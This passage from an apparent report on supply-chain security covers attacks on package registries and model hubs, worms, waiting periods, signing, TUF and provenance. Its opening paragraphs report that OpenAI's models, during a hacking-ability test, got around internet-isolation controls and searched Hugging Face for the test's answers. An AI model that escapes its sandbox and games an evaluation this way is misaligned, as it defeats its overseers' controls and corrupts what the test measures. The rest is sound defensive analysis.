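OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the announcement that same day, unaware of its own part in the attack. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel Hugging Face passwords or keys found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

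OpenAI later said that, during an internal test of their hacking abilities, its models had got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Forlini reports that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to the test. They made about 17,600 attempts or other actions, most of which failed. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and there is no sign that they tried to poison a module. The incident is evidence that an intruder can get deep into a major hub through an uploaded file, but it is weak evidence of what a criminal would do there.

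Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several keys that the company's services used. It closed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the keys. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, which are keys that let a program act for an account. This was a sensible precaution, since a thief with an author's token could upload files under that author's name.

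The company "verified clean" the software it publishes and said it had found no evidence of tampering with users' public models, datasets and applications. The second statement is weaker, but it is probably as much as a company could say within days about millions of repositories belonging to other people.

A pin gives less protection against a compromised hub than against a hijacked account. If the user's software requests a particular commit and accepts whatever the hub returns, an intruder who controls the hub could send different files. To detect this, the software has to hash each file locally and compare the result with a value the user recorded earlier. A clinic that had recorded the hash of its dose adapter before 9 July could check today whether the file had changed, without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

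## The record of software package registries

Attacks on module hubs are fairly new, but criminals have been publishing malicious software packages for years. The best records come from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and PyPI, its counterpart for Python. Both work much like a module hub, in that anyone can publish and a programmer's computer fetches a package by name, often along with many others it depends on. Both registries have changed their rules several times, so there is some evidence about which defences work.

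### Counting malicious packages

Published counts of malicious packages for 2025 differ by a factor of almost 40. Sonatype, which maintains the main Java registry, counted more than 454,600 new ones, according to SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025*. The security company ReversingLabs detected 10,819 on npm, nearly 90 percent of its detections on all registries, according to its *RL SSCS Report 2026*. That implies a total of about 12,000.

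A single account published over 150,000 of the packages within days, about a third of Sonatype's total. A company that counts such a flood as one campaign, or as spam, will report a much lower number. But even without that account, Sonatype's count would be about 25 times ReversingLabs'. A broader definition of malware can probably explain much of the remaining gap, since Sonatype (2026) includes self-copying floods of packages as well as programs that steal passwords. Wider coverage cannot explain much of it, because both companies found most of their malware on npm.

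Sonatype reports 9.8 trillion total downloads from the four largest registries, where nearly all packages are harmless. SC Media misreads this figure as the number of times people downloaded the malicious packages.

Reported trends also depend on the source. GitHub, which owns npm, keeps a public database of security warnings. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that the number of warnings about malicious npm packages rose about 5 percent in the year ending May 2026, from roughly 6,200 to more than 6,500. ReversingLabs found that malicious npm packages more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. The periods overlap only partly, but a change in attacker activity is unlikely to explain so large a difference. GitHub began importing warnings from a second database in July 2026 (*Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems*, 2026), so its next total will probably rise even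 if attacker activity does not.

### Look-alike names, stolen accounts and handed-over projects

Most attackers use their own accounts. They publish a new package and hope people install it by mistake or on someone's recommendation. In the academic dataset behind *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025), 1,155 malicious packages, or 25.9 percent, had names that closely resembled those of popular packages. Reports of malicious packages in that dataset rose from 38 in 2018 to 2,168 in 2024, and 99 percent concerned npm or PyPI.

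Malicious packages can stay on registries for years. *CHASE* (2026) describes one that stole cloud passwords and was downloaded 37,100 times while it was on PyPI, from March 2021 to November 2024. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, reports on eight npm packages that a group of attackers had been publishing since August 2023.

Hijacking an established package is rarer but reaches far more people. In September 2025, an attacker tricked one npm maintainer into revealing login details, then published harmful versions of about 15 packages, including chalk and debug. Together, these packages had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The harmful versions were online for about two hours.

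Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, searched GitHub's warnings from April 2023 to September 2026 for packages that had a harmless history before the first malicious version. There were 1,654 on npm, but they came from only 33 incidents, an average of 50 each. Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 thefts of publishing rights. In six, the attacker controlled the maintainer's account. In the other six, the attacker had only a publishing token, a key that lets a program publish without logging in.

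An attacker may gain publishing rights to a package simply by offering to maintain it. In 2018 the author of event-stream, an npm package with about two million downloads a week, no longer used it and gave publishing rights to a stranger who had offered to maintain it. The new maintainer made some harmless changes, including one that made event-stream load another small package. In October, malicious code appeared in that package. It tried to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet app and did nothing elsewhere, so it stayed on the registry for about seven weeks, until late November. The attacker behind the 2024 xz backdoor also spent a long time earning a tired volunteer's trust.

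Handovers are hard to prevent because honest ones are useful. Volunteers lose interest, and an unmaintained package is itself a risk. PyPI has a formal procedure for giving an abandoned name to a new owner, which *CHASE* counts among the registry's weak points. PyPI handled more than 500 such requests in 2025, and a person at least looks at each one (PyPI, 2025). On Hugging Face, a stranger could simply register the name of an author who had deleted their account.

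### The worms of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 attackers used a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to automate the takeover of packages on npm, the JavaScript package registry. According to GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025), the first wave of the worm, called Shai-Hulud, began with hijacked maintainer accounts. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and keys. If it found an npm publishing token, it could infect that programmer's packages as well. ReversingLabs (2026) reports that two waves in 2025 infected more than 1,000 packages, in an outbreak that exposed an estimated 25,000 code repositories.

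Most victims of the attack made no mistake. They installed a package they had good reason to trust, often automatically, on a day when it was infected.

Security companies call the worm of August 2026 ChainDrop. Microsoft identifies it as a variant of Shai-Hulud and counts more than 400 infected packages from many unrelated publishers. Shai-Hulud was easy to imitate because its full source code had been public since 12 May, according to a Russian news report, *Опубликованы подробности последствий крупнейшей в 2026 году атаки на открытый код* (Antipov, 2026). ChainDrop could add files to a programmer's projects that restarted the worm when someone opened the project in a common code editor or in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and removing the infected package did not remove those files.

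The install figure in the headline of *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) is the ordinary traffic of the affected packages, not a count of infected computers. Elastic Security Labs lists five of the best-known packages, which together have about 1.36 billion downloads a month. These downloads don't measure how many people were affected, and most took place before the attack. Nobody has published a reliable number of victims.

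The attack was still disruptive. In *Ny skadlig kod sprids genom JavaScript ekosystemet* (2026), CERT-SE, Sweden's national computer security team, advised organisations not to install or update any npm packages until the packages' owners confirmed that their releases were clean.

Two smaller cases followed in September. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that the security company Aikido found an older version of the worm in four npm releases, 111 days after it last appeared. Then, on 23 September, attackers published infected versions of two packages from MemTensor, one on npm and one on PyPI. Both packages gave AI systems a longer memory. The npm package was a plugin for OpenClaw, the personal agent whose skills hub attackers had flooded in January and February.

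The MemTensor program could in principle spread between the two registries, but researchers had confirmed only those two packages and had found no sign of wider infection by 28 September (Antipov, 2026, *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*).

### Testing the 43 percent fall on PyPI

ReversingLabs found 891 malicious packages on PyPI in 2025, 43 percent fewer than the 1,575 it found in 2024, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025*. ReversingLabs says the fall coincided with stricter controls, such as mandatory two-factor login, and that such controls are driving attackers to other registries.

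The dates do not fit this explanation well, at least for two-factor login. PyPI has required it for publishing since the beginning of 2024, so the rule was in force throughout both years that ReversingLabs compared. Its effect should have appeared between 2023 and 2024. The figures that ISACA quotes from the previous ReversingLabs report do show a much larger fall then, of more than 85 percent. If both reports counted in the same way, PyPI went from over 10,500 malicious packages in 2023 to 1,575 in 2024. ISACA describes the link with stricter rules as speculation by ReversingLabs researchers.

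The two-factor login rule also may not be enough to explain a fall of 85 percent. It makes accounts harder to steal, but most PyPI malware comes from people who open their own accounts, and they can set up a second factor too. The rule is a nuisance for someone who wants hundreds of accounts and may have deterred a few people.

Other explanations fit the 2025 figures at least as well:

- One flood can distort a year. In March 2024 attackers put nearly 200 look-alike packages on PyPI in a single day, and PyPI had to suspend uploads for a time. If ReversingLabs counted all of them, the fall without that day was from about 1,375 to 891, or 35 percent.
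- PyPI introduced other measures during 2025. It now checks automatically for look-alike names when someone creates a project, which is aimed at exactly the kind of attack that is most common there.
- Some attackers may have moved to npm. PyPI lost 684 malicious packages in ReversingLabs' count while npm gained at least 5,400, so the move could account for about an eighth of npm's increase at most, if the attackers stayed equally productive.
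- ReversingLabs may have detected a smaller share. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, over twice as many as the company's 891 detections. Many reports are duplicates or mistakes, so this doesn't prove that the company missed anything, but it is a reminder that 891 is what one company found.

The improvement may also have been brief. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape*, which covers January to May 2026, found that malware on npm and PyPI was growing at similar rates. These figures come from a different organisation with a different way of counting, but if stricter rules had made PyPI permanently less attractive to attackers than npm, the growth rates would probably have diverged.

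The fall is probably real, since it was large in two successive years. The evidence that stricter controls caused it is weak. For two-factor login in particular, the evidence is weaker for the 43 percent figure than for the less often quoted 85 percent figure.

### What the individual rules can stop

Individual cases are more informative than yearly totals because they show which credentials the attacker had. Two-factor login doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen a publishing token, and in half of the 12 thefts that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, the attacker had only a token. The same thing happened in 2026 to two PyPI packages, litellm (which connects programs to language models) and telnyx, more than two years after PyPI made two-factor login compulsory.

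Registries can limit what someone can do with a stolen token. Since May 2026 npm has offered staged publishing, in which a new version stays hidden until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. A thief with only a token could then upload a harmful version but not release it. This would probably have blocked the harmful releases in the six token thefts, but maintainers have to turn it on. Microsoft found that ChainDrop tested each stolen token to see whether it could publish without a second factor, so such tokens were evidently still common enough in August 2026 to be worth looking for. Shortening token lifetimes helps less against worms, because they use a token soon after stealing it.

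npm has also acted against install scripts, small programs that a package runs on the user's computer during installation. Version 12 of npm's own software turns them off unless the user approves them. In most cases ChainDrop started through such a script, so the new default would have blocked it. Anyone still on an older version had no such protection, and one of Microsoft's first recommendations after the attack was to upgrade.

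The rule does not stop harmful code that runs when a program loads a package rather than during installation. Microsoft (2026) identified an attack of this kind on the AsyncAPI project's packages on 14 July 2026, and the MemTensor packages worked in a similar way. Attackers clearly don't depend on install scripts, although two cases are too few to conclude that they are adapting to the new rule. Turning the scripts off still protects computers that install a package and never use it.

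In July 2026, GitHub summarized these measures and several others it had introduced since March. One freezes an important npm account for 72 hours after someone changes its email address or logs in with a recovery code, which gives the real owner a chance to notice a takeover. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) quotes some programmers who found 72 hours absurdly short, because maintainers take holidays and attackers often strike on a Friday. Another described buying the lapsed domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. Whoever owns the domain receives the author's email and can reset the password. A longer delay wouldn't help, because an author who no longer reads that address won't see the warning. PyPI checks for lapsed domains, which is a better defense against this kind of takeover.

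InfoQ points out that only the moderate changes apply automatically, while the strongest remain optional. GitHub has some reason for this, because a rule that makes publishing harder for 100 volunteers may stop one attacker but also lead several volunteers to abandon their packages, and the event-stream attacker was looking for an abandoned package.

It is too early to measure the effect of the 2026 changes. The new rules were not enough to stop the ChainDrop worm, which infected over 400 packages within weeks of GitHub's summary, but nobody knows how far it would have spread under the old rules.

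### How quickly registries remove malware

PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023), which excluded seven reports that took more than two weeks, found that staff dealt with most reports within about eight hours. In 2025, staff dealt with 66 percent of reports within four hours and 92 percent within a day, and the slowest took four days. The figures suggest a modest improvement, but they are measured from the time of the report and exclude how long a package was online before anyone reported it.

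PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the full timeline for the two packages hijacked that year. The first report of litellm came after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI blocked the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later. The first report of telnyx came after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and the block followed 1 hour and 57 minutes later. PyPI blocked telnyx automatically because the people who reported it had a good record.

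Even this was slow compared with the rate of downloads. Computers downloaded the harmful versions of litellm more than 119,000 times in just over two and a half hours. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of litellm installations at the time took the latest version. Most of the rest had pinned an older one. This is good evidence for pinning, so it is worrying that 99 percent of the projects *Silent Injection* examined did not pin their models.

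### Waiting before adopting a new version

If registries remove most hijacked versions within hours, users can avoid those by waiting to install new versions. Several tools now do this automatically. Yarn and pnpm, two alternative programs for installing npm packages, added a minimum age for new versions in September 2025, and npm's own program followed months later, according to Datadog Security Labs. Since July 2026 Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating a project's packages, has waited three days by default before proposing a new version, except for security fixes.

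The best data on waiting before installing a new release comes from Santos-Grueiro's study of 12 incidents, which involved 41 malicious releases. Half of the releases were online for 3.1 hours or less, and none with a known removal time stayed online for more than two and a half days.

| Waiting period | Malicious releases avoided, out of 41 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 day | 36 |
| 3 days | at least 40 |
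| 7 days | at least 40 |

Santos-Grueiro gives the results for one and seven days, and the three-day result follows from the removal times. The only uncertain case is a release whose removal time is unknown. One day provides most of the benefit, three days add a little, and a week adds no measured gain, so GitHub's choice of three days looks sensible.

The sample favours waiting because it consists of well-documented thefts, mostly of popular packages, which many people watch. A wait of any reasonable length would not have helped against the malicious code in event-stream, which was online for about seven weeks, or the password-stealing malware that stayed on PyPI for more than three and a half years. GitHub concedes that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

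The slow attacks, however, reached fewer computers. The eight npm packages in Arghire's report had 40,000 downloads in about three years, a third of the number that litellm's harmful versions had in an afternoon. Waiting to install new releases therefore helps against the attacks that spread fastest, which are also the hardest to stop in any other way.

If users waited three days before installing new releases, fewer of them would be able to report malicious ones early, but this problem seems manageable. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about litellm, and they would have had nothing to report if everyone had waited. If nine out of ten users had waited, and the first report had taken ten times as long as a result, it would have come after about 13 hours, still well within three days. Automatic scanners can also examine a package without installing it. Elastic's monitoring system flagged ChainDrop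 without a report from a victim.

A waiting period can also fail because of how the software applies it. By default, recent versions of pnpm wait one day before installing a new release, but install it sooner if no older release meets the request. An attacker might also add a harmful file to an old release that has passed users' waiting periods. PyPI prevents this by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old.

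*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) points out that automatic updates became popular because they deliver fixes quickly, but that they deliver malware just as quickly. Like pinning, waiting to install updates therefore delays fixes as well as malware, unless the package's author marks the fixes as urgent.

### Which lessons apply to modules

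Rules about who may publish should work as well for modules as for packages, because they don't depend on what is in the file. Someone who stole the veterinarian's token could not release a new dose adapter if the hub required the veterinarian to approve it with a second factor. Hubs also have reason to adopt such rules soon. If ReversingLabs is right that attackers move to the registry with the weakest controls, a hub like ClawHub, where a week-old account was enough to publish in February 2026, is an attractive target.

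The MemTensor program searched computers for Hugging Face credentials as well as npm and PyPI tokens. A module author who installs one infected package may therefore lose control of their modules, even if the hub's own security has not failed.

Waiting periods are a less certain remedy because they work only if somebody discovers the problem while others wait, and people have discovered problems much less regularly on module hubs. The table compares two package attacks with two of the 2026 module attacks.

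| Attack | Time from harmful version to removal | Would a three-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| litellm on PyPI | 2.5 hours | Yes |
| event-stream on npm | about 7 weeks | No |
| Altered chat templates on Hugging Face | about 2 days | Yes |
| Copied Paperclip skills on skills.sh | 22 days | No |

A waiting period is harder to apply to chat templates than to packages. Each numbered version of a package has its own date, so the installing software can easily work out its age. The attacker on Hugging Face changed the templates in existing repositories, two and four days after the first upload. Software that counted three days from the first upload would have accepted one of the two harmful models immediately. A hub would have to restart the waiting period after every change.

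The larger difference is in how people find the problem. A reviewer can compare a new version of a package with the old one and read only the lines that changed. Many of ChainDrop's releases had no matching change in the project's public source code, which was itself a warning sign. Comparing versions also works for agent skills, since a new installation command or web address would stand out, but it wouldn't reveal a change to the page at an existing address. It works for a retrieval corpus too, though the reviewer still has to know whether the new documents are true.

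Comparing versions line by line does not work for model weights. If a veterinarian retrains a dosing adapter on a corrected handbook, almost all of its 42 million weights change a little. They would also change if someone had added a backdoor, and the comparison could not distinguish the two cases. A three-day wait before installing the update would therefore only delay it, because nobody would know more at the end.

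The nearest substitute is to compare how the two versions behave. The clinic could keep a list of 200 questions, run them through the old and new adapters, and have a vet read the answers that differ. This would take an afternoon and catch the silent change from pounds to kilograms, but like other behavioural tests, it would probably miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

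## Signing and provenance: how they work and where they have failed

Registry rules limit who can publish under a name, but users have to trust the registry to enforce them. With a signature, users can check for themselves who released a file, even if they downloaded it from another site or from a hub that an intruder controls. Package registries have spent several years making signing easy enough for volunteers, and the same tools now work for models.

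### Signing one adapter

Most of these tools rely on Sigstore, a free public signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents its tool for signing models, a joint project with NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Suppose the veterinarian uses it to sign version 4 of the dose adapter:

1. The tool computes a hash of every file in the adapter's folder and puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest.
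2. The veterinarian logs in with an existing account, such as a Google account. Google gives the tool an identity token, a short-lived signed message that contains the veterinarian's email address. The standard for such tokens is OpenID Connect, or OIDC.
3. The tool creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate service, which returns a certificate linking that key to that email address. The certificate is valid for ten minutes.
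4. The tool signs the manifest with the private key and then throws the key away.
5. The tool enters the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but is designed to expose any change to old ones. The entry includes the time.
6. The veterinarian uploads the adapter together with a small signature file.

The clinic's software then hashes the files it received and compares the results with the manifest. It checks the signature with the public key in the certificate and uses the log entry to confirm that the veterinarian signed while the certificate was valid. Finally, it compares the email address and login provider with the ones the clinic expects.

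The short-lived keys solve a problem with PGP, the traditional system, which required authors to keep a private key safe for years and users to find the matching public key and decide whether it was genuine. PyPI has since disabled PGP signatures, and Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) lists usability among the advantages of their replacement. Sigstore leaves no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who gets into the veterinarian's Google account can sign as the veterinarian. The veterinarian can at least search the public log for signatures that somebody else made, but the log also keeps the veterinarian's email address permanently.

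The last comparison is the easiest to get wrong. The person who uploaded the false OpenAI model in May 2026 could have signed it, and the signature would have been valid for the uploader's own identity. The clinic therefore has to learn the veterinarian's address from somewhere other than the module's page. This is difficult for a first download from a stranger but much less of a problem for updates, because the clinic can require the same identity as last time. Someone who took over the veterinarian's hub account, or registered the name after the veterinarian had deleted it, would fail that check unless they also had access to the veterinarian's email account.

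### What the signature covers

A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format uses one signature for the whole manifest, so it can cover settings and templates as well as weights. According to OpenSSF (2025), the signature is a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. Authors can also use their own keys or a company's certificates instead of Sigstore's.

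*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice in which publishers sign a model's weights but not its templates and configuration files, which people often edit afterwards. The attack in that study worked under partial signing, but signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would have prevented it. The harmful chat templates of November 2026 show why signing only the weights is not enough, since the attacker could change the model's behaviour without touching them.

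Converting a model creates another gap. People who run models at home usually download a quantized version, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and is often made by a third party. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that the original developer's signature covers only the full-precision weights. Whoever made the quantized version can sign it too, but that signature doesn't show that the conversion was faithful, because someone who inserted a backdoor during the conversion could also produce a valid signature.

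If an agent skill loads instructions from an external URL, a signature on the skill covers the URL but not the contents of the page. Pinning the skill has the same gap.

### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose version 3 of the adapter gave doses that were too high, and the veterinarian corrected this in version 4. The signature on version 3 remains valid, so an intruder who controlled the hub could send clinics version 3 again (a rollback attack) or keep them on version 3 by never offering anything newer (a freeze attack).

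The Update Framework, or TUF, is a specification designed to prevent both. The publisher of a collection of files maintains four signed lists:

- The targets list contains the name and hash of each file.
- The snapshot list contains the current version number of the targets list, and of any further lists if several people share the work.
- The timestamp list identifies the current snapshot and expires quickly, often after a day.
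- The root list contains the public keys for all four lists. Its owners usually keep their own keys offline, and several of them have to sign any change.

The user's software remembers the highest version number v it has accepted for each list. It accepts a new list only if

v(new) ≥ v(last accepted) and current time < expiry time

The first condition stops a rollback. The second limits a freeze, because an intruder without the timestamp key can't renew the list, and the clinic's software reports a problem after a day. Splitting the keys limits the damage from a theft. The timestamp key is the most likely to be stolen, because it has to be on a server that signs every day, but it can't approve a new file by itself.

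TUF can't protect a new user from a rollback in the same way, since that user's software has no earlier version number to compare against. It also requires somebody to run the signing server reliably. If the veterinarian's server fails over a long weekend, the lists expire and every clinic gets an alarm. Keeping a server running that reliably would be a lot to ask of a hobbyist, but a hub could do it for everyone.

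A pin also prevents rollbacks, but it blocks corrections too. Pins and signatures work best together. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes both for KServe, a widely used program for running models on servers. The pin would catch altered files and redirected names, and the signature would show whether an approved publisher had released the files.

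### Records of how a file was made

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where, how and from what a file was made. The usual format, in-toto, has two main parts. The subject is the file's name and hash, and the predicate is whatever the signer states about the file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a predicate about a build should contain. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the main items as the identity of the build service, its instructions and parameters, the environment variables and the hashes of everything that went into the build.

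For the dose adapter, the inputs would include the base model, the training script and the veterinarian's question-and-answer file. The strength of the evidence depends on who makes the statement, and SLSA grades that strength in levels.

| SLSA build level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists | Helps people find mistakes, such as a release from the wrong source |
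| 2 | A hosted service builds the file and signs the provenance | Reveals changes made after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from them | Makes it hard to forge provenance from inside a build |

A veterinarian who trains the adapter on a home computer can reach level 1, but the clinic has only the veterinarian's account of the training. Level 2 would need a hosted training service that signs a statement of how the adapter was trained.

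None of SLSA's three build levels requires a second person to review the source. An older version had a fourth level that did, and *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) still describes SLSA that way. The current specification covers review in a separate set of levels for source code. The paper also notes that neither SLSA nor Sigstore records which registry delivered a file. If an author uploads the same signed package to two registries, the signatures are identical, so a user who needs to know which registry a file came from must record that separately.

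### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing extends the use of short-lived identity tokens to uploads. A maintainer tells the registry which repository may publish a package and which workflow (a file of automatic build instructions) it must use. When the workflow runs, GitHub or a similar service issues a token that identifies it, and the registry exchanges that token for permission to publish for a few minutes. The maintainer no longer needs a long-lived publishing token, the kind the worms of 2025 and 2026 searched for.

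npm introduced the feature in July 2025. It attaches provenance automatically, except, as GitHub (2025) notes, for packages built from private repositories. npm's documentation describes trusted publishing as an additional way to publish, so a maintainer who turns it on should also revoke any old tokens.

PyPI, which has had trusted publishing for longer, reports that more than 50,000 projects use it and that it accounted for over 20 percent of the files uploaded in 2025. Seventeen percent of that year's uploads, or roughly 660,000 of 3.9 million new files, had an attestation. That is a high share for an optional security feature, probably because of the default setting. According to Sigstore, projects that combine trusted publishing with PyPI's standard GitHub workflow produce attestations without extra work.

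These figures measure how many authors sign but not how many users check the signatures. An attestation does little to stop an attack if no one compares it with an expected identity, though it can still help investigators afterwards. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that people responding to the compromise of Ultralytics, a popular Python package for image recognition, could audit the malicious activity because the project used trusted publishing and attestations.

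According to PyPI's description of its security model, trusted publishing does not show whether someone modified a package before or after the build, and a weakness in the workflow can be as serious as a stolen password.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA signs every model version in NGC, its catalogue, in the OMS format. According to NVIDIA, the signature covers the weights, configuration and related files as a unit. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes Google's prototype for automatically signing models when they are uploaded to Kaggle, Google's data science hub. Automatic signing would probably reach far more authors than asking each to install a tool, as it did on PyPI. But it protects a file only from the moment of upload, so it can't reveal earlier tampering on the author's computer.

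The Hugging Face Hub lets authors sign their commits, the recorded changes to a repository, with a PGP-type key. Signing is needed because Git, the underlying software, accepts any name an author types in. According to Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*, a commit gets a "Verified" badge if its signature matches a key in the author's account, and an "Unverified" badge if the Hub can't verify the signature. An unsigned commit has no badge.

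This badge offers weaker protection than the Sigstore check. Authors add their keys through their hub accounts, so someone who hijacks an account could presumably add a new key and get the same badge. The badge is also meant for people who look at the website, not for a server that fetches the adapter by name every night. Hugging Face states that a signature guarantees where a file came from, not that it is safe.

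The hub runs a separate malware scan of every file at each commit and warns visitors if it finds an unsafe one. A file without a result is not necessarily clean. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says the file may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

Hugging Face added its own form of trusted publishing on 8 June 2026. *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (Hugging Face, 2026) compares it to the systems on npm and PyPI. Authors who use it no longer have to store a hub token in their build system, where malware like the MemTensor program could find it. Trusted publishing suits a company with an automated release process better than a veterinarian who uploads files by hand.

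The available figures suggest that few people who work on models sign anything voluntarily. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 869,437 commits. A third were correctly signed, but only 9.65 percent of the commits that users had pushed themselves were. In the machine learning repositories, 82 of 1,723 contributors (4.75 percent) had correctly signed commits. These repositories hold code, so the share of signed adapters may differ, but there is no obvious reason for it to be higher.

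Checking signatures is rarer still. Kliukovkin found that operators have to arrange for even NVIDIA's signatures to be verified when a model loads. Checking need not add much delay, since hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time in the KServe tests, though a separate pass afterwards added up to 53 percent. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

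### Bills of materials and the Cyber Resilience Act

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both now have fields for AI. SPDX 3.0 has one set of fields for models, including their training and known limitations, and another for datasets, including how the data was collected. CycloneDX calls its version a machine learning bill of materials, or ML-BOM.

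The clinic's bill of materials would list the base model, the adapter, the corpus and the loading library, ideally with a hash for each. The list would be most useful after an attack. When Düzgün published the malicious models in November 2026, a company with complete bills of materials could have searched them for the models' hashes and known within minutes whether it was running one.

However, a bill is only as accurate as its sources. Software that fills it in from the labels on a hub will copy any errors in them, and *Audit Before You Merge* found that many adapters in search results belonged to a different base model. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing such records, which prevents later changes but does not correct an entry that was wrong from the start.

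The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will make these bills of materials compulsory for many products. From 11 December 2027, when the Act's main duties apply, manufacturers of products with digital elements will need a bill that covers at least the components their product uses directly. They must also take due care when they build in other people's components, including free ones. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72.

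The Act doesn't cover free software supplied outside commercial activity, so the veterinarian who gives the adapter away would probably have no duties under it. A company that sold the clinic a finished system would have duties. The required bill of materials doesn't have to be public and only has to cover direct components, so it may list an adapter without listing the data used to train it.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

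On 9 September 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's account to release a malicious version of a legitimate npm package that connects AI agents to other software. This version contained a previously unknown program, named GHAPPIER by researchers, that could let the attacker control a computer remotely. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security company CloudSEK.

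The attacker had permission to change the project's source code and used it to change the release workflow as well. GitHub's servers then built the malicious version, npm accepted it through trusted publishing, and the package received a valid attestation. That attestation is still in Sigstore's public log and correctly identifies the repository, the workflow and the attacker's change to the source.

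CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub or npm that the attacker had exploited, and concluded that "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest". It could not determine how the attacker got access, but suspects malware on a developer's computer.

The harm was probably small. The malicious version was the latest for 35 minutes and 38 seconds, and it acted only when someone started the program, not during installation. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organisation. Waiting a day before installing new versions would have avoided it. Staged publishing would probably have stopped it too if the attacker had access only to the source code. Since September, npm has required a malware scan to finish before anyone can approve a staged package, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

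A larger organisation had the same problem in June 2026, when attackers released malicious npm packages under Red Hat's name. Proulx (2026) writes that the packages had valid SLSA provenance and that trusted publishing accepted them. The provenance also showed that the packages came from a throwaway branch of the source code rather than the protected main branch, but nobody checked. A user who had required releases to come from the main branch would have rejected them.

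### A repository name with a new owner

The other failure, which became public in October 2026, was a flaw in npm's trusted publishing itself. The security company Bloom found that npm identified an authorised repository by its name. GitHub also gives every repository a number that stays the same when the owner renames or transfers it. The identity token contained this number, but npm did not check it. If a maintainer gave up a repository name, a stranger could register it and, without stealing anything, publish new versions of the package.

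Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million monthly downloads in total. The average package had fewer than 700 downloads a month, so most were obscure. Bloom tested the attack on a package of its own, and the release received valid provenance naming the repository that had taken over the old name. Nobody knows whether a criminal ever used the flaw.

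The npm flaw applied only where the maintainer had authorised a repository but never published from it, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). Under the fix GitHub announced on 2 October, a new authorisation expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes something, and the first release ties the authorisation to the repository's permanent identity.

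Bloom had reported the flaw on 6 June, almost four months earlier. GitHub had already acted on the general danger in April, when it added permanent numbers to the default identity field in tokens from new repositories. Without them, the new owner of a recycled name might gain access to the old owner's cloud accounts (GitHub, 2026). The abandoned author names on Hugging Face posed a similar problem. Any system that trusts a name, including a module hub, needs to tie that trust to something that a later owner of the name cannot acquire.

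The table compares what the checks established in each case with the question that would have exposed the attack.

| Case | What the checks correctly confirmed | What they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| GHAPPIER | The package came from the project's repository and its authorised workflow | Whether the maintainer had made the changes |
| Red Hat packages | The package came from an authorised workflow | Whether the source branch was one used for releases |
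| Bloom's test on npm | The package came from a repository with the authorised name | Whether the repository still had the same owner |

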